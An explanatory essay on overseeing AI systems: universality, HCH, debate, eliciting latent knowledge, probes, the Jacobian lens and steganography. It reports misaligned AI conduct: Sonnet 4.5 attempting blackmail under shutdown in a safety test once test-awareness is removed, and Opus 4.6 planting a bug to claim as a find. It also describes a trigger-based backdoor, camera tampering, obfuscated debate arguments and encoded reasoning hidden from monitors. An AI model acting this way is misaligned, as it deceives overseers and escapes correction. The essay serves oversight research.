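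No single overseer can dominate every agent, because some more complicated computation will always know things the overseer doesn't. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers $A[C]$, one for each computation $C$, where a more complicated $C$ gets an overseer with more resources. The family is ascription universal if, for every $C$, the answers of $A[C]$ dominate any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to $C$. In the idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is. In the practical version, the overseer can also examine $C$ and use it as a hint. Christiano hopes that $A[C]$ would need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

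The overseer doesn't have to follow everything the agent does to know what it knows. For instance, someone who uses a program to fit a straight line to a million points probably knows everything the program knows, even though she could never do the calculation by hand.

### Rewards from a universal overseer

Suppose that the overseer rewards each action $a$ with her own expectation of its value, $E_1[U(a)]$, and that the agent chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ gets at least as high a reward. Let $\Phi$ include this comparison and anything else we have learned about the beliefs of the two. If the overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's from our point of view, then

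$$E[U(a_1)\mid\Phi]=E\big[E_1[U(a_1)]\mid\Phi\big]\ \ge\ E\big[E_1[U(a_2)]\mid\Phi\big]=E[U(a_2)\mid\Phi].$$

So we should also expect $a_1$ to be at least as good as $a_2$. For example, an editor who knew everything the story-writing system knew would give −10 to the copied story and 6 to the weaker original one, so the system would do best by writing an original story.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever gets the higher reward. This is most plausible during training, while the overseer is giving rewards, and less so when the agent later faces unfamiliar situations. The overseer must also be able to form an expectation of $U(a)$ and reward the agent accordingly. Her beliefs must dominate those of the whole process that produced the agent, not just the agent's own, because a lookup table's actions can reflect reasons that were used to build the table but aren't stored in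 it.

The conclusion covers only the actions that the agent considered, and it concerns what we should expect rather than what will happen. Christiano thinks this is enough, because the worry about AI was that we expected something bad to happen. In one of his examples, an agent designs a computer with a back door that would let an attacker take control. If the back door would work, a universal overseer will know about it. Someone who searches through a huge number of agents for one that can trick the overseer may find it, so Christiano suggests comparing the overseer with the whole search.

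Such an overseer would probably take more computation to run than the agent, so it would be impractical for her to judge every action. If judging an action takes ten times as much computation as choosing one, and she judges one action in a hundred, she adds 10% to the agent's computation.

### Objections to the definition

According to *Towards formalizing universality*, dominance depends on who is observing, because a universal overseer has to know every fact the observer knows. Christiano might consider a debate universal if he judged it himself, but he could consider a debate judged by Alice universal only if he believed she knew everything he did. He doesn't think this is necessarily a serious problem. If Google's engineers conclude that their system serves its users well, users who disagree with the engineers about the facts may also disagree about the system, as they might with any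 product.

The question matters more if the designers restrict what the overseer sees. An overseer who reads only short, simple questions is harder to manipulate, but she can't use any knowledge that applies only to longer ones. The system can then be universal only from the point of view of an observer who lacks that knowledge, and a commenter asks why anyone else should trust such an observer. Christiano replies by asking us to imagine learning that we would expect good results from an AI if we knew little chemistry. He says we should be fairly happy to learn this, even though the AI might cause an accident that a chemist would have foreseen. But he agrees that needing this argument is a sign that the definition is deficient. He would prefer one based on justified belief, with no reference to an observer, and notes that philosophers have long worked on similar problems without making enough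 progress.

The same commenter shows that a single random bit is enough to break the condition. Suppose the director tosses a coin, sees heads and tells nobody. Let $X$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The director expects $X$ to be 1 but expects the auditor to estimate it at 0.5, so the auditor cannot dominate anyone from her point of view. The commenter suggests a weaker condition,

$$E\big[X\mid E_1[X]\big]=E\big[X\mid E_1[X],\,\Phi(E_1,E_2)\big],$$

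which says that once the director has heard the auditor's estimate of $X$, nothing else about the beliefs of the auditor or the adviser changes her mind. The coin toss passes this test, because the director expects 1 either way.

A reply gives a case that fails the weaker condition too. Suppose exactly one of the two ports will close this autumn, and the auditor and the adviser know which, but the director doesn't. The director tosses a coin to pick a port, heads for the northern one and tails for the southern, and $X$ is now 1 if the port she picked will close. The auditor hasn't seen the coin, so she estimates $X$ at 0.5, and the director has no reason to disagree. But if the coin landed heads and the director then learns that the auditor is certain the northern port will close, the director's expectation jumps to 1. The director could avoid this by telling the auditor about the coin, but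 she could hardly tell her every other fact she knows, so dominance seems too demanding as an exact condition for real people.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objects to ascribing beliefs at all. He had argued earlier that we can't in general infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even if we favour simple explanations, and he thinks the same is true of beliefs. For instance, a chess player who gives away her queen may want to win and think the move is good, or may want to lose and know it is bad. Unless we assume the agent is perfectly rational, we have to decide for ourselves how it is irrational, which Armstrong says amounts to prescribing beliefs rather than ascribing them.

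Christiano replies that he doesn't assume there is a right answer. The overseer has to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure would ascribe, and silly ascriptions don't make this harder. We could say that a program for adding numbers has opinions about which sums please God, but we would have no reason to trust those opinions over the overseer's. An agent is hard to dominate only if it has done some work that makes its beliefs accurate. This seems a good defense of the definition against Armstrong's objection. But the overseer still has to learn everything that an accurate ascription would reveal, and Christiano doesn't explain how in his reply.

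### People consulting people

Christiano's main candidate for a universal overseer is HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to other people, who can pass on parts of theirs, and so on. Suppose the question is whether a story is a copy, and each person can consult ten others. Seven levels below the first person there are ten million people, who can each compare the story with one book. Everyone above them only has to report any match to the person who consulted them. This takes 11,111,111 people in total, and none of them does more than a few minutes' work.

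Nobody would hire so many people to check one story, but AI systems might be able to imitate them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explains a method for this called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer trains a model to imitate how the developer does small tasks. The developer then works on a bigger problem, giving parts of it to that model, and trains a second model to imitate the two of them together. The second model imitates a tree with two levels, and each further round adds a level, so the eighth model would imitate the whole tree that checks the story.

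Advice about where to look would greatly reduce the work the tree has to do. In one of Christiano's idealised versions, HCH scores every possible piece of advice about a question, up to roughly the length of a description of the agent, and then answers the question using the highest-scoring piece. Twenty-four bits are enough to pick out one book in ten million, so the best advice could be very short. But finding it requires a perfect search, which nobody can carry out in general. In practice the overseer would have to get the title from the agent's own computation, for example by sharing the agent's weights or using tools that interpret them. Christiano doesn't think any of the practical schemes he lists could plausibly be universal without some further mechanism.

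### Filtering the answers

A tree of people could itself become dangerous. If some answers persuade their readers to repeat them, those answers will spread. Christiano imagines a tree of $10^{100}$ people, in which this selection could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. The selection might produce something like a daemon made of messages, even though everyone in the tree means well.

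He proposes that HCH should check its own work with a filter. Before the tree returns an answer, the filter asks a filtered version of HCH for the best argument that something is wrong in the transcript of questions and answers behind that answer. It then asks whether the transcript is acceptable given that argument. It does this three times, and if the majority finds a problem, the tree returns a special symbol instead of the answer. The people checking the transcript treat it as evidence that may be misleading, whereas the people who wrote it trusted the answers they received. Universality is meant to ensure that the filter works. If part of the tree is trying to subvert the rest, it presumably knows why its attempt might succeed, so a universal checker will know this too.

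Voting three times helps a great deal if the checks fail independently. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

$$3\times0.001^2\times0.999+0.001^3\approx0.000003,$$

or about three in a million. Voting is possible because the checkers answer a yes-or-no question. Three essays on how to run a country can't outvote one another in the same way.

Checks that use more computation than the work they examine may also fail more often. Suppose an ordinary answer is wrong 10 times in 10,000 and the risk grows in proportion to the computation. A check that uses ten times as much computation is then wrong 100 times in 10,000, but the majority of three independent checks is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. If each check uses 20 times as much, the majority is wrong about 12 times in 10,000, slightly more often than the ordinary answer.

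We have good reason to doubt that the checks would fail independently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated outputs than people do. Suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from a weakness that all three share. Then all three fail together one time in ten thousand, over 30 times as often as a majority of them would fail if the checks were independent.

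Someone who wants to get past the filter can make this worse by choosing what it sees. Perhaps each check fails one time in a thousand because one kind of argument, found in a thousandth of transcripts, always fools it. That argument would then fool all three checks every time, so voting wouldn't help. A hostile part of the tree would look for that argument.

### An agent that does not know what it will do

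RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, and nobody is known to have factored it. Christiano imagines an agent that learns in training to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then to turn on its developers. It behaves perfectly throughout training and for as long as nobody factors the number.

If the agent had worked out that it should wait for a safe moment, it would know about its plan, and so would a universal overseer. But the agent may have made no such plan. It might have a tendency to misbehave when it sees the factors, yet have no belief about what it would do. In the same way, an official who would take a large enough bribe may not know this about himself if nobody has ever offered him one. Dominance covers only beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the agent now, so the overseer can know everything the agent knows and still fail to predict the misbehavior.

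Developers normally look for such behaviour with *adversarial training*. A second system searches for inputs that make the agent misbehave, and the developers train the agent not to misbehave on them. Here the second system would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the right input. Christiano suggests letting it describe the situation instead, as "the agent sees that someone has factored RSA-2048". The overseer then has to judge from the agent's internals how it would act. The rules would have to forbid some descriptions, such as "the agent has killed everyone", because no agent can behave acceptably in a situation that already includes the misbehaviour. The second system must also find every dangerous trigger, since missing even one could lead to a catastrophe.

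### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate* is another way to give an overseer access to what an AI system knows. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judges. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one branch of the full argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this is necessary because an argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be too long to write out in a form a human can judge.

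If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little time can use debate to get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the argument is flawed because its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is, and there are too many steps to search.

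To defend a false statement $F$, the adviser picks a related statement $A$ that an honest debater might make and that is about 50% likely to be true given that $F$ is false. He then argues for two claims, $A$ and "if $A$ then $F$". Logicians count "if $A$ then $F$" as false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Since $F$ is false, the second claim is false if $A$ is true, and the first is false if $A$ is not. Exactly one of his claims is therefore false, but nobody can tell which. He can then defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and an honest opponent can only say that each is 99.9% likely to be true.

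An honest argument can look almost the same to a judge. It too may need 1,024 steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong but he doesn't know which. In either debate, whichever step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano also give an example in which a debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number and none above it. An opponent who always knew which half to dispute could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest proof, but they couldn't find a feature that reliably identified the dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

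The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that the argument is of this suspicious kind. But a physicist may suspect the argument only because, after solving hundreds of problems, she feels it is a messy way to approach the question, and she can't easily justify that feeling to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often entitled to 90% confidence in conclusions they couldn't support with an argument a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

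They conclude that, if the debaters have limited computing power, debate is reliable only for conclusions that the debaters could verify. In complexity theory, this shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class whose positive answers have short proofs that a fast, randomised program can check. Iterated distillation and amplification has the same problem, because a model may break a question into subquestions that it can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without checking all of it.

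### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a debater gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, only gives a probability for each. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Alice therefore has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, whereas the old rules required Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

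Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors in the lower half of some range and none in the upper half. Bob knows there is a factor in one of the halves but not which, so he gives each claim a 50% probability. To win, Alice must say which estimate is too low. If she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will be wrong half the time, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. They construct Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so she must fix her strategy before he chooses his.

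But Bob can also attack correct arguments. If Alice's conclusion needs all of 1,000 claims to be true, he can assign each a probability of 99.9%. She can't show that any of these estimates is too low, but if the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the individual claims change slightly. If her conclusion needed only 900 of the 1,000 claims, Bob's estimates would imply one false claim on average, and the chance of more than 100 false claims would be below 1%, even if the claims weren't independent.

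| | Alice can find a stable argument | All her efficient arguments are unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Her claim is true | She wins if she uses the stable argument | She loses on average |
| Her claim is false | An honest Bob wins on average | An honest Bob wins on average |

So debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The results also assume that Alice can break the problem into parts she can solve, and that the human's judgements of the simplest claims are right. The main results cover problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that someone could check using those judgements. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each claim on its own.

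A system's reasons for knowing that a plan will work may depend on a thousand delicate steps, or on a feel for the subject that it gained from millions of examples. Under these rules, it can't use that knowledge to get the plan approved. The overseer loses a good plan and may never learn what the system knew, but a dishonest system can't win her approval for a bad plan by hiding the flaw where nobody can find it.

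## Can knowledge that a model uses but does not report be read out of it?

When debate fails to bring out what a system knows, an overseer could try to train a readout that answers her questions from the system's internal state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such a readout is hard to train, even when the system seems to have the knowledge. Researchers have since tested many readouts on language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text.

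### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has so many devices that its owner can't operate it herself, so she uses an AI system with two main parts. The *predictor* takes what the vault's camera shows now and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The *planner* searches through many sequences and picks the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

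Suppose one sequence of actions traps the thief and has a 95% chance of producing a video of the diamond on its pedestal. Another lets him take the diamond but tapes a photograph of it over the lens, and has a 99% chance of producing the same video. The planner will pick the second. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this because a better planner might fool all of them. They also think it would be needlessly dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

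The plan works because of the photograph, so it seems that the predictor must know about the photograph. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and explain that the predictor could not have predicted what the camera would show after such a complicated sequence of actions without taking the tampering into account. A single correct prediction is weak evidence for this, since a diamond and a good photograph of one look the same on camera. But a predictor that is also right when the tape comes loose must keep track of the photograph somehow. Its state must therefore vary with the tampering, but a short, fast readout may still be unable to recover the tampering from that state.

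An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even if she doesn't understand how the tampering works.

### Two reporters

A developer could get such answers by training a *reporter*, an extra part that takes the predictor's internal state and a question and returns an answer. She could train it on videos of a weaker AI system running the vault, in which people can tell what happened. She can't train it on the hardest cases, because people would often label them wrongly, so she would have to hope that the reporter also answers questions about those honestly.

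Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people who label the videos both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in the thief's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond among the points and reports the matching place. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

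| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it while a photograph covers the lens | A diamond | No | Yes |

If only the first two cases occur in training, the two reporters get the same score, so the developer can't tell from it which one she has. If she has the human simulator, the planner can still get approval by fooling the camera.

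Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people mislabel ten of 10,000 training videos, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator will match only 9,990.

### Why simplicity and speed may pick the wrong reporter

When two programs fit the same data, researchers often prefer the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the honest reporter and argue that none is sufficient.

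A preference for simplicity could fail if the human simulator is shorter to describe than the direct translator. The direct translator has to contain a description of how the predictor's variables correspond to human ones, which could be very long if the predictor uses concepts that people don't have. The human simulator needs a description of how people interpret videos. If people appear in the predictor's videos, the predictor may already have learned a good model of how they think, and the simulator would only need to contain the location of that model. If, for example, the translation takes ten million bits to describe and the location takes ten thousand, a preference for short programs would select the human simulator.

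A preference for speed can favour a human simulator over a translator. The predictor has already worked out what happened, but the translator still has to look it up, which can be slow. Suppose the vault measures 10 by 10 by 3 metres and the predictor has a variable for every cubic millimetre. A translator that checked every variable would need 300 billion steps. A ten-second video with 24 frames a second and about two million pixels in each frame has about 500 million pixels. A human simulator could spend 100 steps on each pixel and still be six times faster than the translator.

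The simple-knowledge claim would not solve this problem even if it were true. A developer who relies on simplicity or speed to pick the honest reporter needs that reporter to be shorter or faster than every dishonest reporter that fits her data, and the claim doesn't imply that it is.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

Researchers can test a readout on a language model by asking questions whose answers they already know. The usual readout is a probe trained on the model's internal states. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it has a list of a few thousand numbers for each word or piece of a word. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. Such a probe is short and fast. The lists in the model Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers, so a probe with 16-bit weights takes up about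 8 kilobytes, roughly one two-millionth of the model's size.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used linear probes to test whether models contain more factual knowledge than their answers show. They asked versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model then marked each answer as right or wrong.

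They measure a model's knowledge by comparing every right answer to a question with every wrong one:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

The value of $K$ depends on how one scores the answers. *External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as the probability that it will produce a given answer, or that it will output "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. *Internal* scores can also use the model's hidden states, and here they come from a probe that the researchers trained on other questions.

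One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and its probability of saying "True" ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although "Volvo Buses" had not appeared once in the 1,000 answers.

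The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%. This is more impressive the more wrong answers there were, because a random ranking would put a single right answer above four wrong ones 20% of the time, but above 99 only 1% of the time.

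A probe of this kind can only recognise a correct answer among those it is given. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. When Gekhman and colleagues instead took whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe scored highest, this rose to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer. The method is therefore more promising for questions with few possible answers, such as whether the dockers' contract has lapsed.

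Gekhman and colleagues call the difference between internal and external knowledge "hidden knowledge", but it need not affect what the model does. In the most striking cases, the model had the knowledge but kept giving wrong answers. The study therefore doesn't test the simple-knowledge claim, which is about facts that do guide an agent. It does show that an overseer may be able to read out a fact even if the model never states it. The researchers did not test larger models, because collecting and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation.

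### Secrets planted in training

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied facts that models certainly use. They trained three kinds of model to act on a secret while refusing to reveal it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as "reply in Polish", but won't say what the instruction is. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man in another version, while claiming not to know the user's gender. The first and third are based on Gemma 2 9B and the second on Llama 3.3 70B.

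The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required that knowledge. For example, they asked the third model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original Gemma model did no better than chance. The retrained model did about as well as the original did when told the gender. A model trained on the opposite gender would have given different advice, so the advice depended on the secret in the sense of the choice account.

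A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The most effective methods relied on the model's output, without looking inside it. In one, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, in case it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. With these methods the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, though it could have guessed the gender half the time by chance. The methods worked less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

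The researchers also gave the auditor readings from the model's middle layers, such as a list of the words those layers favoured. These readings usually helped, but when someone asked directly for the secret, they helped less than the other methods. A model can refuse such a request without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the part of its state that is read. The readings were more useful when the model needed its secret to answer an ordinary request. Readings from the original model mostly didn't help, so the useful information came from the secret.

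The results show that it matters whether a readout can use a model's *weights* or only its *activations*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the model computes its activations afresh for each text. A secret can be in the weights without showing up in the activations during a refusal, so an overseer who examined only those activations might wrongly conclude that the model had no secret. But a short, fast readout can use the weights by starting the model's reply with "My secret is:", running the model for a few words and copying the result.

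Counted this way, the experiments give the simple-knowledge claim some support. In two of the three kinds of model, a simple readout usually recovered the secret the model was acting on. Recovering it from the third kind was harder but not impossible. The support is limited because each secret was simple and came from a single round of extra training. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model and harder to find.

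An earlier draft of the study shows how artificial training can mislead researchers. Its training data for the secret word contained no unrelated conversations, so the model's activations were biased towards the word all the time, which made the internal readouts look far better than they were. To prevent this, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-word examples in the later version.

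### Why a successful probe is not enough

A successful probe shows that a fact is available in a model's state, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the vault's predictor stores the temperature of the room but doesn't use it to predict videos. A probe could still read the temperature perfectly. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the fact is absent, because the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer, or the model may store the fact in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

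To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This works even for logical facts such as 4 + 17 = 21, which can't themselves be changed, because researchers can replace the part of the model's state that represents 21 with one that represents 22. If the model is working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and uses that intermediate result, its answer should change from 49 to 51.

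Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out many interventions on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their readout, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that a model's state makes it ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. Let $h_\ell$ be the state at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ the state at the last layer, for the same word or a later one. The researchers measure how small changes in the first affect the second, and average the results over positions in a thousand texts:

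$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The result is a table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying a state by its layer's table estimates the state's usual effect on the last layer, and the model's final step turns that estimate into a score for each word. Because of the averaging, the lens shows which words a state tends to make the model produce in general, rather than its effect in one particular text.

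The same method gives each word a direction in the model's state, so the researchers can swap two concepts. They measure how much of the state lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become one with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

In one test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

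To test whether the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

They also built separate probes for the unspoken steps and split each one into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of a typical probe's variation. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions, that figure fell to 6%. Most of what the probes picked out therefore had little effect of its own on the answers.

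### Facts that guide a model unseen

Some facts appear in the lens but swapping them has no effect, and others guide the model without appearing there. Gurnee and colleagues found both cases by giving the model the same passage with different tasks. They used eight passages to study the language a text is written in and eleven to study line width.

| Task | Does the lens find the fact? | Does swapping it change the output? |
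|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in the same language | Yes | No |
| Say how many characters are in a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage with lines of the same width | No | No |

For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The continuation depended on the passage's language, so the model must have been using a different representation of that language. An overseer who found and changed the word "Spanish" could wrongly think she had changed how the model would continue.

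The line widths are a harder case for the simple-knowledge claim. The model started new lines in about the right places, so it was using the width. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of one passage's lines, numbers did appear in the lens, and the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap.

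The experiment shows that this general-purpose lens doesn't reveal every fact that guides a model. But it doesn't refute the claim, because earlier research had found representations of line width in language models by other means, and a short program could also get the width by asking the model.

The distinction matters most when the hidden fact concerns the model's own conduct. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that discovered that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. As it read his emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model said that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for a list of words such as "fake" and "simulation", it said so in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.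 This showed, as reading the words alone could not, that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, though it still refused in most runs without that recognition.

In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model made this decision, before it had written anything that mentioned deception.

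The lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists words without showing how they are related. If it found "contract" and "lapsed", for example, an overseer couldn't tell whether the model was treating the lapse as a fact or only as a possibility. Some of its lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the lens might miss a bad behaviour that the model has practised enough, as it misses the line breaks.

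Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite earlier Anthropic work in which a language model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the result. So even a model that isn't trying to hide anything may give an overseer a false account of what guided it.

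### Measuring what a message hides

Knowledge can also be hidden in what a model writes. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and an overseer can read this reasoning for signs of trouble. But a model might encode information in its phrasing that only readers who know the code can recover. Odd phrasing is an unreliable sign of this, because encoded text can look normal and odd phrasing can be harmless. A statistical comparison would require samples of reasoning known to contain no hidden information, which are hard to get.

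Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead measure how much a message helps two readers with a task. The *receiver* knows the code, and the *sentinel* is a trusted reader with similar abilities who doesn't. Let $U_R$ be the best expected score that the receiver can get without the message, and $U_R(Z)$ the best it can get with message $Z$. If $U_S$ and $U_S(Z)$ are the same quantities for the sentinel, the gap is

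$$\Delta(Z)=\big[U_R(Z)-U_R\big]-\big[U_S(Z)-U_S\big].$$

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each solve 50% of a set of programming problems without the message. With it, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 60%. The message raises the receiver's score by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's 40 gives 0.75, so three-quarters of the message's usefulness is available only to a reader who knows the code.

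The measure extends $\mathcal{V}$-information to any kind of score. Like the value account of dependence, it counts only information that helps someone choose better. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's abilities. They also used it to detect and reduce encoded reasoning.

An overseer can learn from a positive gap that something is hidden in a message without learning what it is. A positive gap is compatible with the simple-knowledge claim, since a short, fast readout may exist for anyone who has the code. But an overseer without the code is in the same position as the importer with the encrypted appendix, except that she knows there is something to look for.

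The gap can also mislead the auditor if the sentinel is a poor match for the receiver. A message that says "use Fermat's little theorem" hides nothing, but it would produce a gap if only the receiver knew the theorem. The auditor can also miss a hidden message if she scores the two readers on the wrong task. Suppose the importer's adviser hides a note about his brother-in-law's empty warehouses in a shipping report. If she scores the readers on whether they can get the sofas delivered on time, the note helps neither of them and the gap is zero. To detect the note, she would have to score them on something like predicting which warehouses are empty, which she probably wouldn't think to do unless she already suspected the adviser.
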